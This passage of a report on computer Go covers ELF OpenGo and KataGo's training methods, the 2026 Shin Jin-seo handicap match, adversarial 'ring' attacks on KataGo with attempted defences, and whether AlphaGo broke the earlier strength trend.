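Yuandong Tian, who had written Darkforest almost alone, led ELF OpenGo, a larger project at Facebook to copy AlphaZero. It reused Darkforest's code for the rules of Go. In the project's best-known result, a prototype trained in April 2018 won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked between third and thirtieth in the world, including Kim Jiseok and Shin Jinseo. Each professional played five games.

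The humans had no time limit, while the program had 50 seconds per move on a single GPU, enough for about 80,000 simulations. Facebook paid the players and offered them a substantial bonus for winning. The program's 20 straight wins imply a true win rate of at least 86% by the one-in-twenty standard used earlier for AlphaGo's matches. The prototype also beat the Leela Zero network of 25 April by 980 games to 18.

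But nobody could repeat the prototype's training, because the team had changed the code while it was running. Tian and colleagues then trained a second network from random weights to get a reproducible result. They used 2,000 V100 GPUs to play 20 million games and eight more to adjust the weights. The run lasted about 16 days, and they judged the network superhuman after nine.

That judgment is indirect, because the second network did not play the professionals. Near the end of training, it won about 60% of its games against the prototype. The team's final model, a version from slightly earlier in training, was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype. Given these results, the second network was very likely stronger than the professionals, whom the prototype beat 20–0.

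#### What was hard to copy

DeepMind's papers left out some settings that strongly affect play. One was the constant that controls how much the search explores. Tian and colleagues tried several values and found that 1.5 worked best. Another was the size of the temporary loss that each search thread records to keep other threads off its path, which they set to 1. The program won only 22% of its games against this default version when the value was 0.1, and 30% when it was 5.

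Training could also go wrong without stopping. Early in the main run, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the games became less varied. The team corrected this by training on equal numbers of wins for each colour. On another occasion, they accidentally gave the policy term in the loss only 1/362 of its proper weight. The program still reached about amateur dan level, but then almost stopped improving. Someone copying the method from the paper could easily have mistaken the effect of such an error for a limit of the method.

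The finished program's strength rose and fell during training, even when the team made the updates much smaller. Ratings based on each network's games against the one before hid some of these declines. The program also never fully mastered ladders, and late in training it still made mistakes on a set of 100 ladder positions. Quadrupling the search to 6,400 simulations reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Tian and colleagues suspect that a convolutional network memorises particular ladders instead of learning the general rule.

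### How KataGo learns faster

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, greatly reduced the computation needed for self-play training. His program KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes several changes to AlphaZero's method and measures the effects of the main ones separately.

In its training games, KataGo ran a full search on a random quarter of turns and a fast search on the rest, and it trained only on positions with a full search. After the first two days, the limit was 1,000 simulations for a full search and 200 for a fast one. The fast searches allowed more games to be played. Each game produces only one result, so the value output needs many games, even if the play is slightly worse. The policy output gets a new target from every position, but it needs the full searches because a short search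 rarely improves on the network's initial prediction.

Suppose a game lasts 200 turns and the program can run two million simulations in total. With 1,000 on every turn, it can play ten games and get 2,000 positions for training its policy. KataGo's mixture uses 1,000 simulations on 50 of the turns and 200 on the other 150, so a game takes 80,000. The program can then play 25 games and get 1,250 positions. That gives it two and a half times as many game results to learn from and five-eighths as many policy targets.

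**Trying unlikely moves without learning to like them.** The random noise that AlphaGo Zero added to its move probabilities does not always uncover a good move, because such a move can look bad after one simulation and the search may then ignore it. KataGo guarantees every move that it tries from the current position a minimum number of simulations:

minimum = √(2 × P × T)

where P is the move's probability after adding the noise and T is the total number of simulations so far. A move with a probability of 0.02 gets at least √(2 × 0.02 × 900), or 6, of the first 900.

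Most of these moves really are bad, and a network trained to match the search would learn to give them some probability. Before training, KataGo subtracts the forced simulations from each move's count, unless the move turned out good enough that the search would have chosen it anyway. Wu calls this policy target pruning.

KataGo uses global pooling to carry information across the whole board. In two or three places, the network computes the average and maximum of some planes over the whole board and passes these numbers to every point. Without this, the convolutional layers in KataGo's smallest network can carry information at most 14 points, while opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart. Larger networks can reach across, but only through many layers. Global pooling helps with ko fights, where the right move in one corner may depend on threats in another.

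KataGo's network learns to predict both the next move and the opponent's reply. KataGo never uses the predicted reply in play, but learning to predict it improves the layers that both predictions share. The idea came from Darkforest.

**Predicting territory and score.** KataGo's network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game and what the final score will be, as well as the winner. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone does not identify the mistake, but the ownership predictions for that corner will have large errors. The network therefore needs fewer games to learn from it. The CGI team had used similar training targets with human games. To get reliable final scores, KataGo plays its training games to the end instead of resigning, but it searches less once the winner is fairly clear.

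Wu also put back some of the Go knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had dropped. The network's input planes mark liberties, ladders and areas that are certain to survive, and small changes to the rules for passing shorten the end of each game.

### What each change was worth

Wu trained a series of KataGo versions for about two days each, leaving out one technique at a time. The last column below shows how many times faster the full program reached each weaker version's strength.

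| Technique removed | Elo after about two days | Speedup from the technique |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | – |
| Varied search length | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced simulations and target pruning | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Predicting territory and score | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and passing rules | 1,168 | 1.55 |

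No single technique dominates, and the six factors multiply to a speedup of about 9.1 times. The first four, which could apply to many other games, account for a factor of 3.6, and the last two for a factor of 2.6.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the techniques work independently, which nobody tested. Wu thinks the product, 9.1, is too low because the benefit of several techniques was still growing when the short runs ended. It would also be too low if the techniques overlap, as AlphaGo's policy and value networks do.

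Compared with ELF OpenGo, KataGo achieved a much larger reduction in computation, roughly fiftyfold. ELF's final network needed 2,000 GPUs for 13 or 14 days, or about 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on an average of about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. Wu got a similar factor when he estimated the computation in the self-play games directly.

KataGo had a modest but consistent lead over ELF, winning 60% to 64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches under different conditions. This corresponds to 69 to 96 Elo points.

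Some of the reduction in computation beyond the factor of 9.1 probably came from starting with small networks, as Leela Zero also did. Every version in the table started this way, so comparing them does not measure the effect. By Wu's measure, one evaluation by KataGo's first network took about a twenty-fourth as much computation as one by its last. Wu also mentions differences in infrastructure, whose effect he could not test without thousands of GPUs.

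| KataGo network | Day when training on it ended | Elo relative to ELF | Rough human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks | 0.75 | −1,276 | Top amateur |
| 10 blocks | 1.75 | −850 | Strong professional |
| 15 blocks | 7.5 | −329 | Superhuman |
| 20 blocks | 19 | +76 | Superhuman |

The human equivalents are approximate because the ratings come from games against other programs. Even so, KataGo apparently reached professional strength after less than two days on about 20 GPUs. Wu reports that several people had used his code to train a program to strong amateur level within days on a single GPU.

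KataGo needed about a tenth as much computation as Leela Zero. This figure is less certain because some of Leela Zero's training records had disappeared. Leela Zero had also learned partly from ELF's games, and Wu did not count the computation used to generate them.

KataGo learned to play under different rules, on boards from 9-by-9 to 19-by-19, and with varied komi and handicaps. It overtook ELF even though about half its training games were on boards smaller than the 19-by-19 board ELF used.

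### DeepMind's own saving

The AI company OpenAI estimated that AlphaZero, a year later, reached AlphaGo Zero's strength with one-eighth of the computation. A factor of two comes from the number of simulations per move in the training games, which fell from 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero to 800 in AlphaZero.

Some of the rest may come from dropping the matches between each new network and the previous best, as AlphaZero did. Tian and colleagues trained small networks by both methods for 12 hours, and the one trained by AlphaZero's method won all 100 games between them. The researchers think it won because the machines training it never had to wait for a match to finish.

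The factor of eight is a rough estimate. DeepMind never published how many chips played AlphaGo Zero's training games, as Tian and colleagues point out, and OpenAI counted only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. ELF OpenGo was a copy of AlphaZero with its own, probably different, efficiency, so this factor can't be multiplied by KataGo's factor of fifty to give a saving of 400.

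### How far behind the copies were

The delay below runs from the first AlphaGo paper in January 2016 for DeepZenGo and Fine Art, and from the AlphaGo Zero paper in October 2017 for the others. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Program | Evidence of strength | Delay | Computation used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZenGo | Lost 2–1 to Cho Chikun, November 2016 | 10 months | – |
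| Fine Art | Won about 90% against champions online, from February 2017 | 13 months | – |
| ELF OpenGo prototype | Beat professionals 20–0, spring 2018 | About 6 months | – |
| ELF OpenGo, final network | Stronger than the prototype, by February 2019 | At most 16 months | 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero | Superhuman by February 2019 | At most 16 months | About ten times KataGo's |
| Minigo | Similar to Leela Zero by February 2019 | At most 16 months | – |
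| KataGo | Beat ELF's final network, 2019 | Less than 2 years | 1.4 GPU-years |

DeepZenGo is the one program here without good evidence that it was superhuman at the date shown.

### Papers, chips and shared code

The first AlphaGo paper made the largest visible difference to other teams. Fine Art went from an idea to beating world champions in about nine months with a design taken largely from that paper, and the older programs improved at the same time. Power attributes the general rise in strength to programmers who saw AlphaGo succeed and adopted deep learning. The paper also showed that the approach could work. Kato had doubted that anyone could train a useful value network, but his team soon had one.

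According to the American Go E-Journal, Demis Hassabis said in May 2017 that Fine Art and DeepZenGo had reached about 9 dan with similar techniques, and that he expected other companies to learn from DeepMind's next paper. They did, but they had to do extra work because the paper left out some settings.

Cheaper hardware mainly determined who could afford to take part, though its effect is harder to measure. New GPUs allowed DeepZenGo to play at professional level on one machine, and volunteers could train Leela Zero with chips made for computer games. But better chips do not explain why KataGo needed less computation than ELF, since both used V100s. Facebook also did not have faster hardware than DeepMind. ELF produced about one training move per second on each GPU, while AlphaGo Zero produced 2.5 on each of its machines.

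Shared code and data mattered most after 2017. The *SAI* researchers built their program from Leela Zero's code and trained it on a university's computers. Facebook released ELF's 20 million training games and 1,500 intermediate networks, and Leela Zero learned from games played by ELF networks. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) says KataGo reached superhuman strength much faster than ELF or Leela Zero, but Wu built on both. He took one search setting from SAI and others from Leela Zero, measured progress against Leela Zero's old networks, and based his search lengths partly on an experiment that a contributor had posted on Leela Zero's discussion page.

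## How far above the best humans the programs stand, 2018 to 2026

Once programs were winning nearly every even game against professionals, those results could no longer show how large their lead was. A program one stone stronger than its opponent and one three stones stronger both win almost every even game, but handicap games can measure the difference. In January 2018, Fine Art won 30 of 34 games while giving its opponents a two-stone handicap, an early sign that the gap was more than a stone.

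Lee Sedol retired in November 2019 and played a farewell match that December against HanDol, a program from the South Korean company NHN. He took two stones in the first game and won after 92 moves, when HanDol missed a capture Lee had set up with move 78. He then lost an even game after 122 moves and another two-stone game after 181. In both handicap games Lee still gave White 7½ points of komi, which reduced his two-stone advantage to the value of one stone.

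### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He chose to take two stones in every game, and KataGo received only half a point of komi. Most people in the Go world thought a single win would be a success for him, according to the Chinese site Guancha (2026).

Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. Yangcheng Evening News (2026) reports that KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. It ran on four RTX 3090 gaming graphics cards, according to a DoNews brief.

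KataGo also played without its handicap mode, which the Go teacher Nate Morse explained to Lantz in *go lives*. During training, a copy of KataGo with many simulations per move plays a copy with few, and learns which risky moves a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly. Without the mode, KataGo plays as if its opponent were its equal, which is a poor way to catch up from far behind.

Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves, Lee Bok-jin (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. KataGo's first move was so strange that Shin took it for an attempt to exploit him. He played too defensively, then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre, which he lost.

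On 19 July Shin won by 4½ points. He opened with the "flying dagger", a long, difficult corner sequence he had memorised. It filled a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. In the middle of the game he briefly thought he was losing.

In the third game, on 21 July, he avoided big fights, built up a large area across the top and centre, and won by 11½ points.

Some English-language coverage left out the most important condition, the two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* opens by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, without mentioning the handicap. Cheon Byeong-hyeok (2026) was more careful in the Segye Ilbo, describing the second game as the first official win over KataGo, though with two stones. Even with the handicap stated, the claim would be wrong without the word "official", because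 people had beaten KataGo years earlier by exploiting a flaw.

Shin himself told Kim (2026), in an interview for the newspaper Busan Ilbo, that he did not think he had won but was now sure people could narrow the gap. He said games without a handicap were still too hard.

### What two stones are worth

By the rule of thumb from the first section, two stones without komi are worth 21 points. Estimates of Shin's actual starting lead ranged from 17 to 18½ points. With the 7½ points of komi that Lee gave HanDol, two stones would have been worth 10 to 11½ points.

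If Shin started 18½ points ahead, he lost 14 points of his lead in the second game and only 7 in the third. Morse noted that 7 points is about what moving first is worth, but he doubted that Shin could hold his own against KataGo by taking Black without komi. He was right to be sceptical, because Shin was deliberately giving up points to simplify the position, and in an even game he would have no lead to give up.

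The wins and losses are a better guide, although there were only three games. Morse says Fine Art wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game, he would win at least two out of three about once in 36 tries, so his chances were probably better than that. One likely reason is that he had five hours, while the casual games allow a minute per move.

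By the one-in-twenty standard used for AlphaGo's matches, Shin's true chance of winning each game could have been as low as 14%. That is a deficit of about 315 Elo points, or roughly one more stone at Labelle's rate for professionals. So under the match conditions KataGo was at most about 2½ stones stronger than Shin. The three games set no useful lower limit, but Shin's view of even games and professionals' long record of losses make a gap of less than a stone hard to believe.

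Being unable to calculate during Shin's turns probably weakened KataGo by less than half a stone. The second game took 4 hours and 50 minutes. KataGo played about 150 moves at 20 seconds each, or 50 minutes, which left Shin about 96 seconds per move. Using Shin's time as well would have given KataGo almost six times as long to calculate, or about 2½ doublings. At the 50 or so Elo points that a doubling was worth to AlphaGo's cluster, this comes to about 130 points. The benefit would be smaller whenever KataGo had prepared for the wrong reply. Nobody has published a similar estimate for the handicap mode, which may have mattered more. Morse thought KataGo could have won the second game with it.

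The sponsors plan to repeat the match every year. Morse says next year's match may have both the handicap mode and the extra thinking time.

### Programs and professionals both improved

The 2026 result is weak evidence of how far AlphaGo was ahead of people in 2017, because both the programs and the human players have changed since then. AlphaGo never played a public handicap game against a professional, so there is no direct comparison.

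The programs have become stronger. A contributor to the forum thread *Anyone else looking forward to this?* informally estimates that the best ones, even on home computers, are at least two stones stronger than AlphaGo, but doesn't specify which version.

Professionals improved too. The essayist Henrik Karlsson describes research that used a Go program to judge professionals' moves in tournament games. The average quality of the moves was roughly flat from 1950 to the mid-2010s and then rose. About 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from a program. The other 60% came from moves that differed from the program's choices, so players were doing more than copying.

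The change came about 18 months after AlphaGo's match with Lee, around the time that Leela Zero appeared. Professionals had only AlphaGo's game records to study, but with Leela Zero they could try any reply and see how the program answered. An amateur dan player who commented on Karlsson's essay found this very helpful, because the reason for a move often becomes clear only when someone tests the obvious objection to it. The timing is consistent with this access having caused the change, but doesn't prove it.

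Karlsson first wrote that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest players of the years before AI. He withdrew the claim after the writer Gwern pointed out that the graph showed only the average and the uncertainty around it. We cannot work out from an average how many stones a player like Shin has gained. His flying dagger sequence is a good example of gains from memorisation. Morse says KataGo's search treated the sequence as a difficult fight in which a person would go wrong, but Shin had learned the answers from KataGo.

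The gap between programs and professionals has not obviously closed. Fine Art now wins about 90% of its games at a two-stone handicap, close to its 88% in January 2018. Tencent may have strengthened the program since then. If so, professionals have improved about as much as it has.

Morse thinks KataGo is within one stone of perfect play, and probably within the value of komi. This estimate, added to a gap of one or two stones between KataGo and Shin, roughly agrees with the old guess that a perfect player would be three ranks above the top professionals. But Morse's main evidence is that strong programs beat each other by tiny margins. Programs that learned in similar ways can share blind spots, and then their games would be close however far they were from perfect play.

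### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

KataGo had such a blind spot. In work first released in 2022, Wang and colleagues found it by training a second program solely to beat KataGo, a method they call victim-play. The attacking program starts from random weights and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side's moves. Its search uses KataGo's network instead of its own to predict KataGo's replies.

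The attackers therefore needed to run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone can with an open-source program, but they did not need to read its weights. An untrained program playing at random would lose every game to KataGo and learn slowly, so they first trained theirs against early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved to stronger versions with more search as it improved.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It exploited the scoring rules. KataGo passed while the attacker still had a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory. A human player would consider those stones dead, but under Tromp-Taylor scoring they kept the territory around them from counting for KataGo.

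This trick had little to do with the ordinary game, so Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker, whose method was more serious. The attacker makes a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and the capture decides the game.

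| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is superhuman at both search settings. The attacker used 600 simulations, and its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo surprisingly little, probably because the same network evaluated the positions the search reached.

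The attacker is otherwise a terrible Go player. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe all four results. AlphaGo's development versions had produced smaller contradictions of this kind, but some researchers had expected them to fade as players became stronger.

A human expert learned the ring method and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attacker also beat other strong programs that it had never trained against, so KataGo was not the only program with the flaw.

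### Attempts to repair the flaw

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The share of self-play games that started from these positions was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others.

The original attacker could no longer beat the retrained KataGo, but after more training against the new networks, it found variations that worked. One beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 simulations per move. Another beat the May 2024 network in 56%, even though KataGo had 65,536 simulations per move. A person could handle the new rings about as easily as the old ones.

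A different attacker found a flaw that did not involve a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, where the rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, but won fewer when KataGo searched more.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker against each other in turn for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat every attacker it had met, but the last attacker, which it had not yet trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations, using less than 5% of the computation that went into the defended network.

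The third experiment tested whether convolutional networks caused the weakness, since they might have trouble following a ring all the way round. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant points directly. It reached professional level but also lost to ring attacks. The researchers now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program may rarely have to defend a ring.

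In 2026 Morse described the obvious attacks as "sort of patched" and said that anyone trying them on KataGo would fail. This is plausible for known attacks, but earlier networks also resisted the attacks known at the time, then lost to a newly trained attacker. Morse cites no test of the current network against a new attacker. He expects that many other weaknesses exist, most of them harder for people to understand than the ring, though Shin used none of them in Seoul.

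Whether KataGo is superhuman therefore depends on what the word means. Handicap games and even games support the usual meaning, that the program beats the best people when both sides simply try to play well, and the handicap games put its lead at perhaps one to two and a half stones. The ring games show that KataGo is not superhuman in the stronger sense of seeing everything a person sees. For at least four years after it passed the best professionals, it could lose a large group in a way that an amateur would have noticed.

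## Whether the jump broke the earlier trend

Go programs went from about amateur 6 dan in March 2015 to beating the world's best professionals by January 2017. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought AlphaGo contained very little new technology and "yet it broke trends on Go performance". Whether it did depends on how one defines the earlier trend, and the records support very different definitions.

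### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts measures a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years early it came. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A technology that had been gaining two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the invention came 95 years early.

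years ahead = (gain since the last data point / earlier yearly rate) − years since the last data point

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls the jump "robust" only if a researcher also judges that the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to be a clear departure from it.

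The earlier rate is the average rate of progress between two past data points, which the researcher chooses. AI Impacts usually assumes linear or exponential growth. It accepts a new, faster rate only after two unusually fast points in a row.

AI Impacts does not seem to have finished this calculation for Go. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) has 21 completed case studies, including chess and image recognition, but none on Go. An older version of the group's project list, quoted in Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, proposed the calculation, using Elo adjusted for hardware, and described recent Go programs as a particularly important case. The proposal is missing from the group's *Promising research projects* (2018), last updated in 2021. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions a similar claim,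 that AlphaZero was a jump in playing several games with one system, but says the group had not investigated it.

By comparison, the largest jump in computer chess between 1984 and 2018 equaled four years of progress at the earlier rate, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. The jump came in 2008, and new hardware caused part of it.

### What the old trend was

Wedd's graph at computer-go.info covers 1989 to 2017 but has no fitted rate. Grace estimated in 2013 that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Her evidence for the 1990s came from the Ing prize matches, which showed uneven improvement averaging a little under one stone a year. The lowest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, then did not change for years at a time. The prize handicaps went down in two-stone steps, so the matches could not detect smaller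 improvements.

The opponents in those matches also varied. According to the list at computer-go.info, HandTalk failed at 15 stones in 1993 against three 12-year-olds ranked amateur 3 dan. It won at that handicap in 1995 against a 9-year-old and two 10-year-old youth champions.

For other early years, Grace used informed guesses from the Go wiki Sensei's Library and from David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go. Fotland warned that data from before programs played on KGS is poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments. The KGS ratings from 2009 to 2013 are better evidence, and they also show an improvement of about one grade a year.

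Three rates can be calculated from the matches with Wedd's conversion rules. In November 1989 Goliath lost to a 6-dan amateur despite receiving 17 handicap stones, which suggests a strength of at most 11½ kyu. In 1991, against 5-dan players, it won with 17 stones and lost with 15, which also fits 11½ kyu. For 2006 the table uses the 6 kyu that the best hand-written programs reached on KGS, and for 2012 it uses Zen's four-stone win against Takemiya.

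| Period | From | To | Grades gained | Grades per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period, November 1989 to March 2015 | 11½ kyu | 6 dan | 16½ | 0.65 |
| Fast years, September 2006 to March 2012 | 6 kyu | 5½ dan | 10½ | 1.9 |
| Slow years, March 2012 to March 2015 | 5½ dan | 6 dan | ½ | 0.17 |

The whole-period rate is lower than Grace's rate of one grade a year, at which a program that was 6 dan in 2015 would have been about 20 kyu in 1989, not 11½. Grace's rate may be closer to the truth, because games against children who gave them 17 stones probably made the early programs look stronger than they were. Wedd's graph also leaves out games with handicaps of 18 or more stones, including Martin Müller's win in August 1998, when he gave The Many Faces of Go 29 stones. Müller was a 5-dan amateur, so by Wedd's rules the program was weaker than about 24 kyu. But Müller may have known how to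 exploit it, as Gailly did with HandTalk.

### The jump in grades

AlphaGo's strength on this scale is also an estimate. It won 80% of its games against Fan Hui, who counts as 6⅔ dan. That implies a lead of about one stone, which puts AlphaGo at about 7⅔ dan in October 2015. It had the same win rate against Lee Sedol, a 9 dan, which puts it at about 10 dan in March 2016. The best evidence for May 2017 is its 60 online wins, which imply a lead of at least two stones over professionals who were mostly 9 dan and put AlphaGo at about 11 dan or higher.

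The table measures every gain from the 6 dan level of March 2015. The gain by the Seoul match was four grades, which would have taken 6.1 years at the whole-period trend of 0.65 grades a year. It took one year, so AlphaGo was 5.1 years ahead of that trend.

| Date | AlphaGo's grade | Gain | Years ahead, whole-period rate | Years ahead, fast rate | Years ahead, slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
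| October 2015 | 7⅔ dan | 1⅔ | 2.0 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| March 2016 | 10 dan | 4 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 23 |
| May 2017 | 11 dan | 5 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 28 |

The size of the jump depends far more on the choice of baseline than on the choice of match. There was hardly a jump if earlier progress is taken at the fast rate, but the slow rate gives a jump equal to more than two decades of progress.

The slow rate is the least reliable of the three because it rests on a difference of half a grade between two estimates, and the one for March 2015 could be wrong by a stone and a half. If the best programs were really 7½ dan that month, AlphaGo was less than three years ahead in Seoul. If they were still 5½ dan, the old rate was zero and the jump, measured in years at that rate, was infinitely large. AI Impacts' test for robustness is meant to screen out trends this irregular.

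The same error of a stone and a half affects the whole-period result much less. The lead in Seoul then ranges from about 2½ to 8 years.

A reasonable compromise is to start the trend in 2006, when programs began to use the new kind of search, and to include the slow years. On that basis, programs gained 11 grades in 8½ years, or 1.3 a year, and AlphaGo was two years ahead of the trend in Seoul. AI Impacts' rules allow for this, because researchers may decide after a few slow years that a trend was less steep than it had seemed.

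Much of AlphaGo's gain also made up for earlier slow progress. The KGS ratings suggested that programs would keep improving by one grade a year after Zen's win in March 2012. At that rate, they would have reached 9½ dan by March 2016, only half a grade below AlphaGo's estimated strength. The formula does not account for this because it starts from the last data point, in March 2015, when programs had already fallen behind that trend.

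Even DeepMind's decision to play Fan Hui affects the result. When applied strictly, the method compares each new point with the one before it and recalculates the old rate each time. The Fan Hui match is then a jump of 9.4 years at the slow rate, just short of substantial. Adding that match to the record raises the earlier rate to 0.61 grades a year, so the Lee match is a jump of only 3.4 years. Without the Fan Hui match, the program that played Lee would have been 23 years ahead.

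### The jump in Elo

No list of Elo ratings for Go programs goes back to 1989, but their grades can be converted to Elo. In the European records, one grade is worth about 50 Elo points at 5 kyu, 100 at 1 dan and 220 at 6 dan. If grades weaker than 5 kyu are also worth 50 points each, and the values between the three known points are interpolated, programs gained about 56 points a year over the whole period, 190 in the fast years and 35 in the slow ones. The rate for the whole period is close to the roughly 50 points a year that Grace found for chess.

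The starting point for the next table is Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929. AlphaGo's ratings come from DeepMind's 2017 paper.

| Version | Elo gain over Crazy Stone | Years ahead, whole-period rate | Years ahead, fast rate | Years ahead, slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 1,215 | 21 | 6 | 34 |
| March 2016 | 1,810 | 31 | 9 | 50 |
| Master, May 2017 | 2,929 | 50 | 13 | 81 |

Almost every entry is now a substantial jump, partly because the higher grades are worth more Elo. At 250 points each, the four grades gained by March 2016 come to about 1,000 points, which would put AlphaGo 17 years ahead of the whole-period trend instead of five. Changing the unit can also make jumps in other trends larger. Sempere found that Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight was one year ahead of the trend in the time needed to circle the Earth, but 27½ years ahead of the trend in the logarithm of that time.

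The rest of the difference comes from AlphaGo's ratings, which depend largely on games between programs. They put Fan Hui 979 points above Crazy Stone, so Crazy Stone should beat him about once in 280 games. Results between people and programs suggest a smaller gap of roughly 700 points, based on Franz-Josef Dickhut's 3–1 win over Crazy Stone and Fan Hui's European rating, which was a little over two grades higher than Dickhut's.

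This comparison also suggests that the grade table's figure for October 2015 is too low. The comparison puts Fan Hui about three grades above Crazy Stone, while Wedd's rules put him less than one grade above it. AlphaGo would then have gained about four grades by October, putting it 5½ years ahead of the whole-period trend instead of two years.

Grades are probably the better unit here, since they are based on games against people at both the start and the end of the period. Elo is better suited to measuring how reliably one program beats another, but then the older ratings should also come from games between programs, and the converted ones do not.

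### Three ways to shrink the jump

Rival neural-network programs were also improving in the winter of 2015–16. If Zen19X's 7 dan rank on KGS in January 2016 is used as the last data point before the Seoul match, AlphaGo's gain falls from four grades to three. Its lead over the slow trend falls from 23 years to under eight, mainly because Zen's improvement makes that trend faster. Its lead over the whole-period trend falls only from 5.1 years to 4.4.

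However, this mixes two scales. Zen reached 6 dan on KGS in March 2012, and using KGS grades at both ends puts AlphaGo about 11 years ahead of the slow trend. The rivals' ranks don't affect the jump of October 2015 either, because Zen19X and the 5-dan version of Darkforest reached them after AlphaGo had played Fan Hui. They are better evidence that the slow years were ending anyway.

**Equal hardware.** With 48 CPUs and one GPU, AlphaGo was rated only 252 points above Crazy Stone, a lead of about four years at 56 points a year, rather than 21. This comparison removes AlphaGo's extra hardware, but the earlier rate still includes gains from faster computers. Grace estimates that those gains accounted for about half of the earlier progress, so a fair comparison should also halve the rate, which makes the lead about eight years.

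Adding a second GPU raises it by two decades, to 28 years. The measurement is Elo adjusted for hardware, which AI Impacts once proposed.

The public saw AlphaGo only a few times, and the program may have improved more gradually inside DeepMind than those appearances suggest. Neither *Nature* paper gives dated ratings for versions before October 2015, so the evidence for this is indirect.

The program that Maddison and colleagues described in December 2014 is a possible starting point, since two of its developers went on to build AlphaGo. Its neural network won 11% of games against Pachi running 100,000 rollouts per move, and the full program, which added search, won 87% of games against the network alone. These results suggest that the full program was about as strong as that version of Pachi. A stronger setting of Pachi was rated 1,298 in DeepMind's later tournament, so the 2014 program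 was probably below 1,300. AlphaGo was rated 3,144 ten months after that program was described.

That is at least 180 Elo points a month, and the work must have gone through stages. In DeepMind's ablations, adding the value network to a program with a policy network and rollouts gained 474 points, and running it on a cluster gained another 250. If the team built the program in that order, each of these last two steps added less than 500 points. But DeepMind made the ablated versions afterwards, so their ratings don't show how strong the program was at any given date.

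The pace is easier to follow after October 2015. AlphaGo gained 595 points in the five months before the Seoul match and 1,119 more in the next nine and a half months, before Master appeared online. Both rates are a little under 120 points a month. This looks more like rapid, continuous improvement than a single jump, although two intervals are too few to establish a steady rate.

The distinction matters when asking whether DeepMind's researchers could see the result coming, which they probably could, at least by the summer of 2015. But it does little to reconcile AlphaGo with the old Elo trend, because 120 points a month is 1,440 a year, more than seven times the rate of the fast years. Even if the ratings exaggerate the gains by a factor of two, the pace was far faster than any in the earlier record.

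### Thirty years or less than two

In a 2020 page for AI Impacts, Grace instead divides the history of computer Go at the level of a human beginner. Grace estimates that programs took up to 19 years to reach that level after the first program in 1968, and more than 30 years from there to reach superhuman play in 2017. The 30 years are a minimum, since programs may have passed beginners well before 1987.

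Yet the leading programs took only 22 months to go from about 6 dan, in March 2015, to Master's online wins. Both figures are right because they cover very different ranges of strength. On Wedd's scale, a beginner at 30 kyu is 38 grades below a top professional at 9 dan. Programs had gained 35 of those grades by March 2015, and AlphaGo gained the other three. At the average rate for the whole period, three grades would have taken about four and a half years.

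The shorter figure also depends on measuring from just before the jump. "Amateur dan level" covers a wide range, and programs had entered it long before 2015. Crazy Stone's win against Kaori Aoba with a seven-stone handicap in December 2008 corresponds to about 1 dan. By January 2017, eight years later, programs had demonstrably passed 9 dan, which is eight grades higher. That average matches Grace's rate of one grade a year, although three of the eight grades came in the last two years.

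## The dispute over breakthrough and concentrated effort

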